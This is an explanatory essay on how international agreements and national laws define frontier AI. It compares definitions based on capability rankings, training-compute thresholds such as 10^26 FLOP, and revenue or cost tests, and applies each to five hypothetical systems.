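# Defining frontier AI and catastrophic AI capability in international agreements and national laws

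## What a legal definition of dangerous AI has to do

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time. Since 2023 governments have written special rules for it, because a model good enough to help a chemist or a network engineer may also be good enough to help someone make a weapon or shut down a hospital's computers. These rules apply to a few systems and leave thousands of others alone, so drafters have to define which systems are covered.

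Lawmakers and treaty drafters have defined dangerous AI in several ways. Some compare a model with the most capable existing ones. Others measure the computation used to train it, test it for dangerous capabilities, set a threshold of harm, or consider what its developers built it for. Each method covers different systems, so the burden falls on different companies and countries.

### Models, compute and tests

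Most of these rules concern foundation models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines as general-purpose AI models that people can adapt to a wide range of uses. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. A *system* is one or more models together with whatever makes them usable, such as a chat window and a content filter.

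Developers train a model by using software to repeatedly adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the training data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. When a developer puts the weights online for download, the model has open weights, and the developer can't take back the copies. Distillation is a cheaper way to make a good model, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

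Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a count, though people often mistake it for a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week (604,800 seconds), it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take 100,000 such chips a little over five weeks, and longer in practice, because chips rarely work at their rated speed.

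A capability evaluation is any systematic assessment of what a model can do. One kind is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Other evaluations can be much more elaborate. In an uplift study, for instance, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with only the internet, and the difference between the groups' results is the model's contribution.

### Declarations, treaties, statutes and regulations

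The harm from a loose definition depends on the kind of document it appears in. A political declaration is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and more than two dozen other governments signed at a British summit in 2023. Under international law, a treaty binds the states that join it. A statute, passed by a legislature, binds people and companies directly.

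"Regulation" has more than one meaning. In American usage, it means a detailed rule that a government agency issues under powers from a statute. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, uses it for all binding legal rules of this sort, including statutes. The European Union's AI Act is also formally a Regulation, although legislators passed it. The American sense is more useful for asking who may change a definition later.

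Nobody pays a fine for misreading a declaration, so its drafters can afford vague words. Statutes and treaties are less forgiving.

### Three jobs

Most basically, a definition has to establish who must follow the rule. Schuett splits the scope of a law into what it covers, who must obey it, where it applies and when. A definition of "frontier model" answers the "what", but a model can't carry out legal duties such as filing reports, so drafters must also tie each model to a company or a public body. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study for California's governor, advises against defining the companies without reference to their models. A test based on staff numbers could miss a small firm with a very influential model (the report points to the Chinese developer DeepSeek) and would catch large companies in other industries that are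 only trying AI out.

People also need to know in advance that the rule applies to them. This is fair, and in many places the law requires it. Schuett traces the requirement to the principle of legal certainty in EU law and to the American vagueness doctrine, under which a statute fails if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Timing makes this difficult for AI. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but learns the results of evaluations only once the model exists, and its effect on society only after release. Duties about the choice of training data make little sense if the developer discovers after release that the law covered the model all along.

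A legal definition also has to let someone other than the developer check whether it applies. Bommasani and colleagues warn against letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, citing an earlier New York policy on AI that resulted in widespread "null compliance". Some measures are easier to check than others. Firms that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's secrets, and outsiders with access to a model can rerun an evaluation. The size of a training dataset, however, may be impossible to confirm from outside. Checking is harder between states, because the outsider may be a rival government.

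### Too much and too little

Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive when it covers cases that don't need regulating, given the aim of the rule, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. He shows that a single phrase can have both faults. For example, a law that covers machines able to achieve goals in the world would include a harmless program that plays board games. It would also miss a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car doesn't achieve its goals, even though that failure is what makes it dangerous.

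Whether a definition has either fault depends on the rule's aim. A law that omits small biology models is too narrow if legislators fear an engineered pandemic, but not if they only want to hear about the largest general-purpose models. So an argument about whether a definition works is often an argument about what the rule is for.

Schuett adds that a definition should be precise, understandable, practicable to apply, and flexible enough to survive technical progress. These requirements conflict, because a number is precise but becomes outdated, while a broad phrase lasts longer but leaves companies unsure whether it covers them.

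### The chain of proxies

Legislators ultimately care about risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Risk is very hard to measure, so they measure something else in its place. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

There is evidence for both links, from compute to ability and from ability to risk. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as the compute used to train it grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. Smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities. More able models can do more damage when misused, and Heim and Koessler add that more people will use and rely on them, so their failures can do more harm.

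But compute is only loosely related to capability, and capability to risk. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year. Improvements made after the main training run can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as who can use it and how well defended their targets are. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm.

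The Institute for Law and AI also cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A developer could train a model using just less compute than the legal threshold. Heim and Koessler worry less about this because, with a given method, a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. That is a fair reply to deliberate evasion, but it doesn't address the slow improvement of methods, which makes compute a weaker proxy even when no one is trying to evade the law.

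Some legal definitions for older technologies have become outdated, and others have left loopholes. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it defined by theoretical operating speed, but ordinary computers kept exceeding the threshold. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the same institute, recounts that officials raised the threshold six times within a decade and that the controls still grew steadily less effective. The Outer Space Treaty's drafters wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of space and banned placing them "in orbit". That wording left room for the Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system, which could carry a nuclear warhead through space without strictly putting it in orbit.

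In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose using compute, which is easy to measure early, as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The results of capability tests would then trigger safety measures. Risk estimates would mainly help to decide which capabilities are too dangerous. They think an ideal rule would limit risk directly, for example by stating that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. But they concede that nobody can yet estimate such likelihoods reliably enough to base a decision on them alone.

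### Descriptive and normative definitions

A descriptive definition sorts systems by properties that someone can measure, such as compute or a test score, so two engineers with the same records should get the same answer. A normative definition sorts systems by a judgement of purpose, acceptability or danger, and the engineers may disagree about that judgement even when they agree on every fact.

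Actual legal definitions mix criteria that can be tested with criteria that require judgement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". An engineer can test a model's performance, but someone has to judge whether a risk is "serious".

A numerical limit on risk also requires judgement. American aviation authorities require the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can work with these figures, but somebody had to decide how much danger was tolerable in return for flights and electricity. For AI, according to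 Koessler and colleagues, such a decision involves weighing harms against benefits, settling how much the cost of precautions should count, and choosing what to do when all of this is uncertain.

The property a definition uses matters as well as the number it sets. Even a highly technical definition treats one feature of AI as the important one. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* cites a finding by Murdick and others that the definition of "AI research" affects which metrics people use to judge which country is ahead. This is one reason to doubt that any definition can be neutral.

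### A broad statute and a detailed rule

Legislatures have long eased the conflict between precision and flexibility by writing a broad definition into a statute and leaving an agency to fill in and revise the details. According to the Institute for Law and AI, a statute takes a lot of time and resources to pass, but it has democratic legitimacy and stands up better in court, while an agency has more technical expertise and can move faster. The 2023 executive order, though not a statute, followed this pattern. It described the dangerous models in words, directed the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions and keep them up to date, and supplied a compute threshold to use in the meantime.

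Agency rulemaking is still slow compared with the growth of training compute. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports that agencies estimate they take between six months and more than four years to issue a rule, with an average of three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, the compute behind a typical large model would grow 128-fold in the FDA's average time to issue a rule. Congress can order a quicker procedure, and agencies can skip steps for good cause, but someone has to plan for this in advance.

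An agency also needs clear authority to define the term, because a court may otherwise impose its own reading. For example, an American energy statute covered "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy ruled that this meant motors of between a quarter of a horsepower and three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of one horsepower or more wasn't small. In 2011 the court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. The Supreme Court has since ended this kind of deference in *Loper Bright*, so a court today would decide for itself which reading was more faithful to the statute. The Institute for Law and AI expects similar disputes over "frontier model" unless Congress expressly gives an agency the power to define it. Van Arsdale and Frazier note that American pesticide law already grants a power of this kind,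 since a "pest" includes any organism that the responsible official declares to be one.

A treaty has no such agency behind it unless the parties agree to create one.

### Five test systems

Definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same cases. The five hypothetical systems below serve this purpose.

| System | What it is | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| A | A general-purpose model that leads the benchmarks | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
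| B | A small model distilled from A and nearly as capable | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| C | A narrow model for biological design | 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| D | A general-purpose model that led the benchmarks two years ago, with open weights | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| E | A copy of A that a defence ministry runs | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Most drafters have System A in mind, and a definition that does not cover it has failed. Each of the other systems challenges a different assumption. B has nearly the same abilities as A but used one five-hundredth of the compute. C used even less compute and can do very little outside biology, but that limit is not reassuring if the concern is biological harm. D is no longer the best at anything, but anyone can download and modify it, and no government can recall it.

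E and A are the same model, with identical weights. They differ in who runs them and for what purpose. Every measurement of compute or ability gives the same result for both, so a definition based only on those measurements can't distinguish them. The Institute for Law and AI observes that a model available only to the military creates different risks from one open to the public. Tests of the model can't show whether a law or treaty should treat the two differently.

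## Frontier AI defined by comparison with the best existing models

The simplest way to define frontier AI is to include any model at least as good as the best existing ones. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written in preparation for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Governments and companies have since reused the phrase with small changes, some of them important, and the EU's AI Act contains closely similar wording.

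### The Bletchley and Seoul wording

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) gives a longer version. It describes the frontier as "highly capable general-purpose AI models", including foundation models, that can do "a wide variety of tasks". It also includes some narrow AI, where this might have harmful capabilities. The definition ends with the comparison: "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The European Union and 28 countries agreed to the declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

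It is unclear whether the comparison applies to narrow AI. The UK government's earlier briefing, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), treated dangerous narrow AI as separate from frontier AI and said the summit would discuss it in some cases. The declaration includes it in the frontier. If the comparison applies to both general-purpose models and narrow AI, a model that designs proteins has to match the most advanced models, but nobody has specified at which tasks, and it can't match them at tasks such as drafting contracts. If the comparison applies only to general-purpose models, any narrow AI that could cause harm is at the frontier, however old it is.

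"Today's" is also ambiguous. It could mean the day the governments agreed the text, which would fix the standard at its November 2023 level and let more models meet it every year, or it could mean the day someone applies the definition. British officials seem to have meant the second. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) lists what the definition covered "as of October 2023", which makes sense only if officials expected the list to change.

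In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced promises by sixteen AI companies. The definition in AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) covers "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The drafters removed "today's" and the clause on narrow AI from the earlier wording, and added "systems". Nine of the companies were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), and Zhipu.ai (China). Ministers at the same summit issued a separate statement, which relies more on dangerous capabilities.

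The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, but only for frontier models and systems. A company whose models trail the best has therefore promised very little, and the commitments don't specify who decides whether its models trail. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six of the original sixteen are missing from its list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Any of them could argue that it had no frontier model that required a policy, and the definition would make that hard to refute.

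### "Most advanced", with no test

In October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, G7 leaders agreed two texts that use a still looser phrase, "the most advanced AI systems". One of them, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, offers voluntary guidance to developers of these systems, including foundation models and generative AI. It contains no benchmark, date or number to separate the most advanced systems from the rest. The companion *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* extends the same wording to organisations that only use such systems.

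The organisations that have reported on their compliance give some idea of how people read this definition. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process*, the first reports came out in April 2025. The organisations that filed them included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several Japanese telecoms companies and Fayston Preparatory School. A school can volunteer for a code of conduct without harming anyone, but if a statute used the same words, it would be unclear whether the school had to comply.

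India's 2026 summit produced two similar voluntary promises, which the government announced as the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) describes the participants as leading frontier companies and India's domestic innovators, so a company didn't need one of the world's best models to take part.

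These commitments were separate from the summit's main declaration, which 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed. The passage of the declaration quoted in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) concerns "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" in general.

Other international texts have no frontier category. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in 2024, has one broad definition of an AI system. Its parties must adjust their measures to the likelihood and severity of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under that approach, a simple program that decides who gets welfare payments could need more attention than the world's best chatbot. The UN General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI covers only non-military systems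 and also treats them as one class.

### A year behind the best

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, has had to revise its definition. When it began in July 2023, it defined frontier models as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model, because none can exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, so no organisation would have been eligible under that reading.

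The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". Performance can be measured with ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum says it wanted a wider membership than the makers of the very best models.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed that independent auditors examine the leading AI companies. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art", judged by a wide range of tests of general ability. They chose capabilities over compute or spending because capabilities are more directly related to risk. They regard their definition as similar to the Forum's, except that theirs gives systems a central place.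 For example, they count a company as a developer if it takes somebody else's model and gives it tools that make it much more capable.

A November 2026 report from an AI committee of the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, defines frontier AI without a time lag or a number. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the work. Zeng also belonged to the writing group, most of whose members work at Chinese institutions. The contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, as well as European researchers.

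*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI as models at the frontier of capability "in general-purpose or specialized domains", plus the agents and robots that people build on them. It expressly rejects fixed thresholds for training compute or model size. Whether a system qualifies also depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings, so the same model might be frontier AI when it can run commands on a company's servers and ordinary AI when used in a chat window. This definition is realistic about where danger comes from, but it would be very hard to enforce because a customer could change a system's legal status by changing its settings. The report is a scholarly study and states that it does not speak for any government.

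### How a model leaves the frontier

Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, call the frontier under a capability definition "a moving capability boundary". A little notation shows what follows from the movement. Suppose one score could measure capability, and write F(t) for the best score that any model has reached by date t. Under "match or exceed", the definition covers a model with score c on date t if

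c ≥ F(t).

Some existing model always sets F(t), so at least one model always meets the definition. Nobody has to amend the definition when models improve, whereas American officials had to amend their limits on computer speed. But F(t) never falls, and once a better model appears, F(t) exceeds the old model's c. The old model then no longer meets the definition, even though its c has not changed.

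Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 set the highest score in August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for the OpenAI model of that name, the highest as of September 2026. GPT-5 therefore met the definition in August 2025 but missed it by 17 points in September 2026. Its original weights had the same capabilities on both dates, so if they could help somebody attack a hospital's network in 2025, they still could in 2026.

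With a one-year lag, the condition becomes c ≥ F(t − 1 year), and a model stays covered for a year after a better one overtakes it. It is hard to settle whether GPT-5 still qualified in September 2026, because the bar depends on the best score in September 2025. If the best score had risen evenly, by about 1.3 points a month, the bar would be roughly 151 and GPT-5 would just miss it. In practice, scores jump when a company releases a model. If GPT-5 was still the leader in September 2025, the bar was its own score of 150, and it would just pass.

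The Forum's test compares a model with all other models that have been in wide use for a year, so GPT-5 would keep its frontier status until a better model had been in wide use that long. A new model that scored 149, one point below GPT-5, would have to beat GPT-5 to qualify, so the rule would cover GPT-5 but not the newer model.

Whether a rule should stop covering older models depends on its purpose. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on the frontier partly because people understand new systems least. If the aim is to study unfamiliar abilities, it is reasonable to relax the rule for a model once it has been in use for a year and researchers know what it does. Some dangers also shrink with time, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair the weaknesses that an older model could exploit. The danger from biological weapons may not shrink in the same way, because better models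 don't make people harder to infect. A rule meant to prevent that kind of harm needs a fixed standard that doesn't change as models improve.

The width of the frontier also depends on the speed of progress, which isn't necessarily related to danger. At the pace between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, a one-year lag covers models up to about 16 points behind the leader. If progress slowed to two points a year, a model three points behind would fall outside the definition. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope. They may overstate this, since slower progress at the top would also give competitors time to catch up, but it is still odd for a definition to narrow because the leader has stalled.

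Companies would have trouble planning under such a rule. Before training a model, a developer would have to guess how capable both that model and its rivals' future models would be. A rival's release could suddenly end the developer's legal duties. Brundage and colleagues accept that cruder measures such as compute or revenue are often more predictable and easier to administer, and they want any official version of their threshold to be easy to revise.

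### Who keeps the list?

To apply a comparison, someone has to determine which models are best and which tests to rank them by, but none of these definitions specifies who. The choice of tests matters because one model may lead in programming and another in biology. Brundage and colleagues specify "a broad suite" of benchmarks and the Forum "a range", but neither lists them. Leaving the benchmarks unnamed is good enough for a research proposal or a membership rule.

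Without an official list of frontier AI models, people choose their own examples. *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*, a Centre for Future Generations article published soon after the Bletchley summit, listed ChatGPT, Dall-E 3, Claude and Midjourney. Dall-E 3 and Midjourney make pictures, so it's doubtful that they could perform "a wide variety of tasks". Such loose usage could affect how courts interpret a law. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* notes that courts in many places read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean by "frontier AI".

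The best model may also be secret. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers might use some dangerous systems only inside the company. If a secret model well ahead of every public one counts among "the most advanced models", it raises the threshold to a level outsiders don't know, and the best public models may fall below the frontier without anyone noticing. Comparing only with public models is safer. The definition still covers the secret model because it exceeds the public ones, and its developer can tell because it knows both scores. The Forum's reference to "widely deployed" models has this advantage, whether or not the Forum intended it.

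This solves the problem of definition, but a regulator still can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists. The problem is worse between rival governments, because a state that hides its best model avoids scrutiny of that model and also keeps the common standard low, so more of its rivals' models stay above that standard.

### The five test systems

The table applies the main versions to the five hypothetical systems, reading "today's" as the day of application.

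| System | Match or exceed the best | Forum's 12-month test | One-year lag | General or specialised frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the leading model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, distilled from A | Doubtful, as it is slightly weaker | Yes, if it beats every model in wide use for a year | Yes, if A's lead is under a year | Probably |
| C, biological design | Unclear under Bletchley, no under Seoul | No | No | Yes, if it leads in its field |
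| D, the leader of two years ago | No | No, once a better model has been in wide use for a year | No | No, unless new tools bring it back |
| E, the military copy of A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the report omits military uses |

System B is the best argument for comparing capabilities, because it used very little compute but performs close to System A when tested on what models can do. System C falls outside most versions of this definition because it would score badly on any general benchmark. Brundage and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular kinds of risk. Meeting any one of them would be enough for a system to be covered.

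D is the most worrying omission. British officials predicted in 2023 that open-source models would "almost certainly improve behind the Frontier". If they were right, a strict comparison with the best models will usually miss open-source ones, which no one can withdraw once they are released. Brundage and colleagues leave open-weight models aside because, they say, auditing them raises different problems. Someone could also train D further and connect it to new tools. The result might be as capable as a current frontier system, and a regulator may have no company to contact about it.

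E passes every test that A passes, because their weights are identical. But the defence ministry, unlike the companies, made none of the Seoul commitments. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose are for developers, so they wouldn't cover a ministry that only runs a copy of A.

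## Definition by training compute

Under a compute threshold, a developer adds up the floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model and compares the total with a number set in law, so models don't need to be ranked against each other. American lawmakers have mostly chosen 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that was introduced in a 2023 executive order and is now in the laws of three states.

### Counting the operations

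For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The formula multiplies by six because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. One multiplication and one addition are used to make a prediction, and about four more operations are used to work out how to change the parameter to improve the next prediction.

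Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, makes a good example because Meta published the figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is almost four times the 10²⁵ FLOP at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but well under half of the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold with the same number of parameters.

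Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these models N in the formula should count only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters can therefore take less compute to train than one with 405 billion. The formula is also less accurate for reinforcement learning than for the main training run. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts, and producing the attempts takes compute too.

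An auditor can check total training compute separately by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each one actually performs per second and by the length of the run. For example, 16,000 chips each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 69 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who understated the number of training tokens would still have to account for the extra chip time.

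### How 10²⁶ spread

Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10²⁶ figure as a temporary threshold. It covered any model trained with more than that number of "integer or floating-point operations", as quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Including integer operations closed an easy loophole, since chips can do some of the work in whole numbers. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them.

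President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already borrowed its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, first in SB 1047. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and also any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. The second criterion would have let the law cover later models that reached that performance with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped this criterion and instead required that the training compute both exceed 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. The final version also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP costing over $10 million.

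Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 requires less of developers, mainly that they publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but his objection to the threshold applies equally to it.

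*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications", so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

Under this counting rule, a model can be a frontier model even though its maker has no duties under the law. Suppose a small company downloads a model that somebody else trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning it. The new version is a frontier model because the count includes the original training run. But the company is probably not a "frontier developer", since the law reserves that term for a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold.

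New York replaced its first definition of a frontier model with California's. The bill published in the New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own training compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), drops the cost floor and the distillation clause, repeats California's definition almost word for word, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

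Illinois followed with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that it uses the same threshold and a similar rule for counting modifications, and also requires yearly independent audits for large developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and many of its duties begin in 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three states' laws apply to any developer whose models people there can use, which in practice means every major developer in the world.

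Congress may also adopt the 10²⁶ threshold. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from 2026, used it, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. In July, the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the threshold. They describe the bill as part of the same framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. By contrast, the White House's 2026 order on voluntary oversight of frontier models contains no compute threshold and leaves the matter to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring.

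South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The draft that the government published in 2025 also used 10²⁶ FLOP and added conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is.

### Revenue and cost tests

Most of these laws add a financial test to spare small companies the heaviest duties. In California, any frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only a "large frontier developer", with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The revenue of affiliated companies counts, so a large company can't avoid these extra duties by developing its models through a small subsidiary. New York and Illinois use the same revenue figure.

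A revenue test leaves out well-funded laboratories with few customers. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train the best model in the world and sell nothing, and California's law would impose only the lighter duties on it. New York's original bill would have covered such a start-up because it defined a "large developer" by spending, as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. The bill exempted accredited universities for academic research.

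The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to a company only if it exceeded the thresholds for both revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Law or bill | Who has the heavier duties |
|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| New York's RAISE Act as first passed | Developers that have spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models |
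| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over three years |

The start-up with no sales would fall outside both federal tiers, however much it spent. The Great American AI Act draft went further by making revenue above $50 million a condition of being a frontier developer at all, so the start-up would have had no duties as one.

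A minimum training cost works differently, because it changes which models the law covers. If p is the market price of one operation, a law that requires both 10²⁶ FLOP and a cost of $100 million covers a model only when

C > max(10²⁶, $100 million ÷ p).

At a price of $1 for 10¹⁸ operations, SB 1047's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million are equivalent. If the price halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the law would no longer cover a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶. SB 1047 would have let an agency revise the compute threshold from 2027, but the statute fixed the $100 million, so the law would have narrowed as computing became cheaper. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly joined the same two figures with "or" instead of "and", so a model would have to exceed only one of them. That bill would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, however cheap computing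 became.

### More models above the threshold

The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP is still small, but forecasters expect it to grow quickly. No model on the market had crossed the threshold when President Biden adopted it, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a critique published by the Center for Data Innovation. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, cites Epoch AI's count of at least 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025 and says only a handful are believed to have passed 10²⁶.

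Epoch, which both writers cite, projects that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ by 2027 and 239 by 2030, and that 357 will exceed 10²⁵ by 2030. If these projections are right, about two-thirds of the models above the European threshold in 2030 will also exceed the American one, so the difference between the thresholds will matter much less than it does now. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows fourfold a year, and at that rate it would cover the tenfold gap between the thresholds in about 20 months.

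Maldonado objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. Whether this is a fault depends on the law's aim. SB 53's stated aim is to track the frontier and avoid burdening smaller companies behind it, and a threshold that covers 239 models clearly no longer tracks the frontier. If the aim is to prevent catastrophes, though, the number of models doesn't matter. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030 will probably be more capable than Grok 3 was, and it won't be any safer because 200 others are like it. The burden on companies may also grow more slowly than the number of models, because a company needs only one safety framework however many models it makes.

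### More capability below it

Meanwhile, developers are learning to do more with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to predict text to a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. They used results from more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023.

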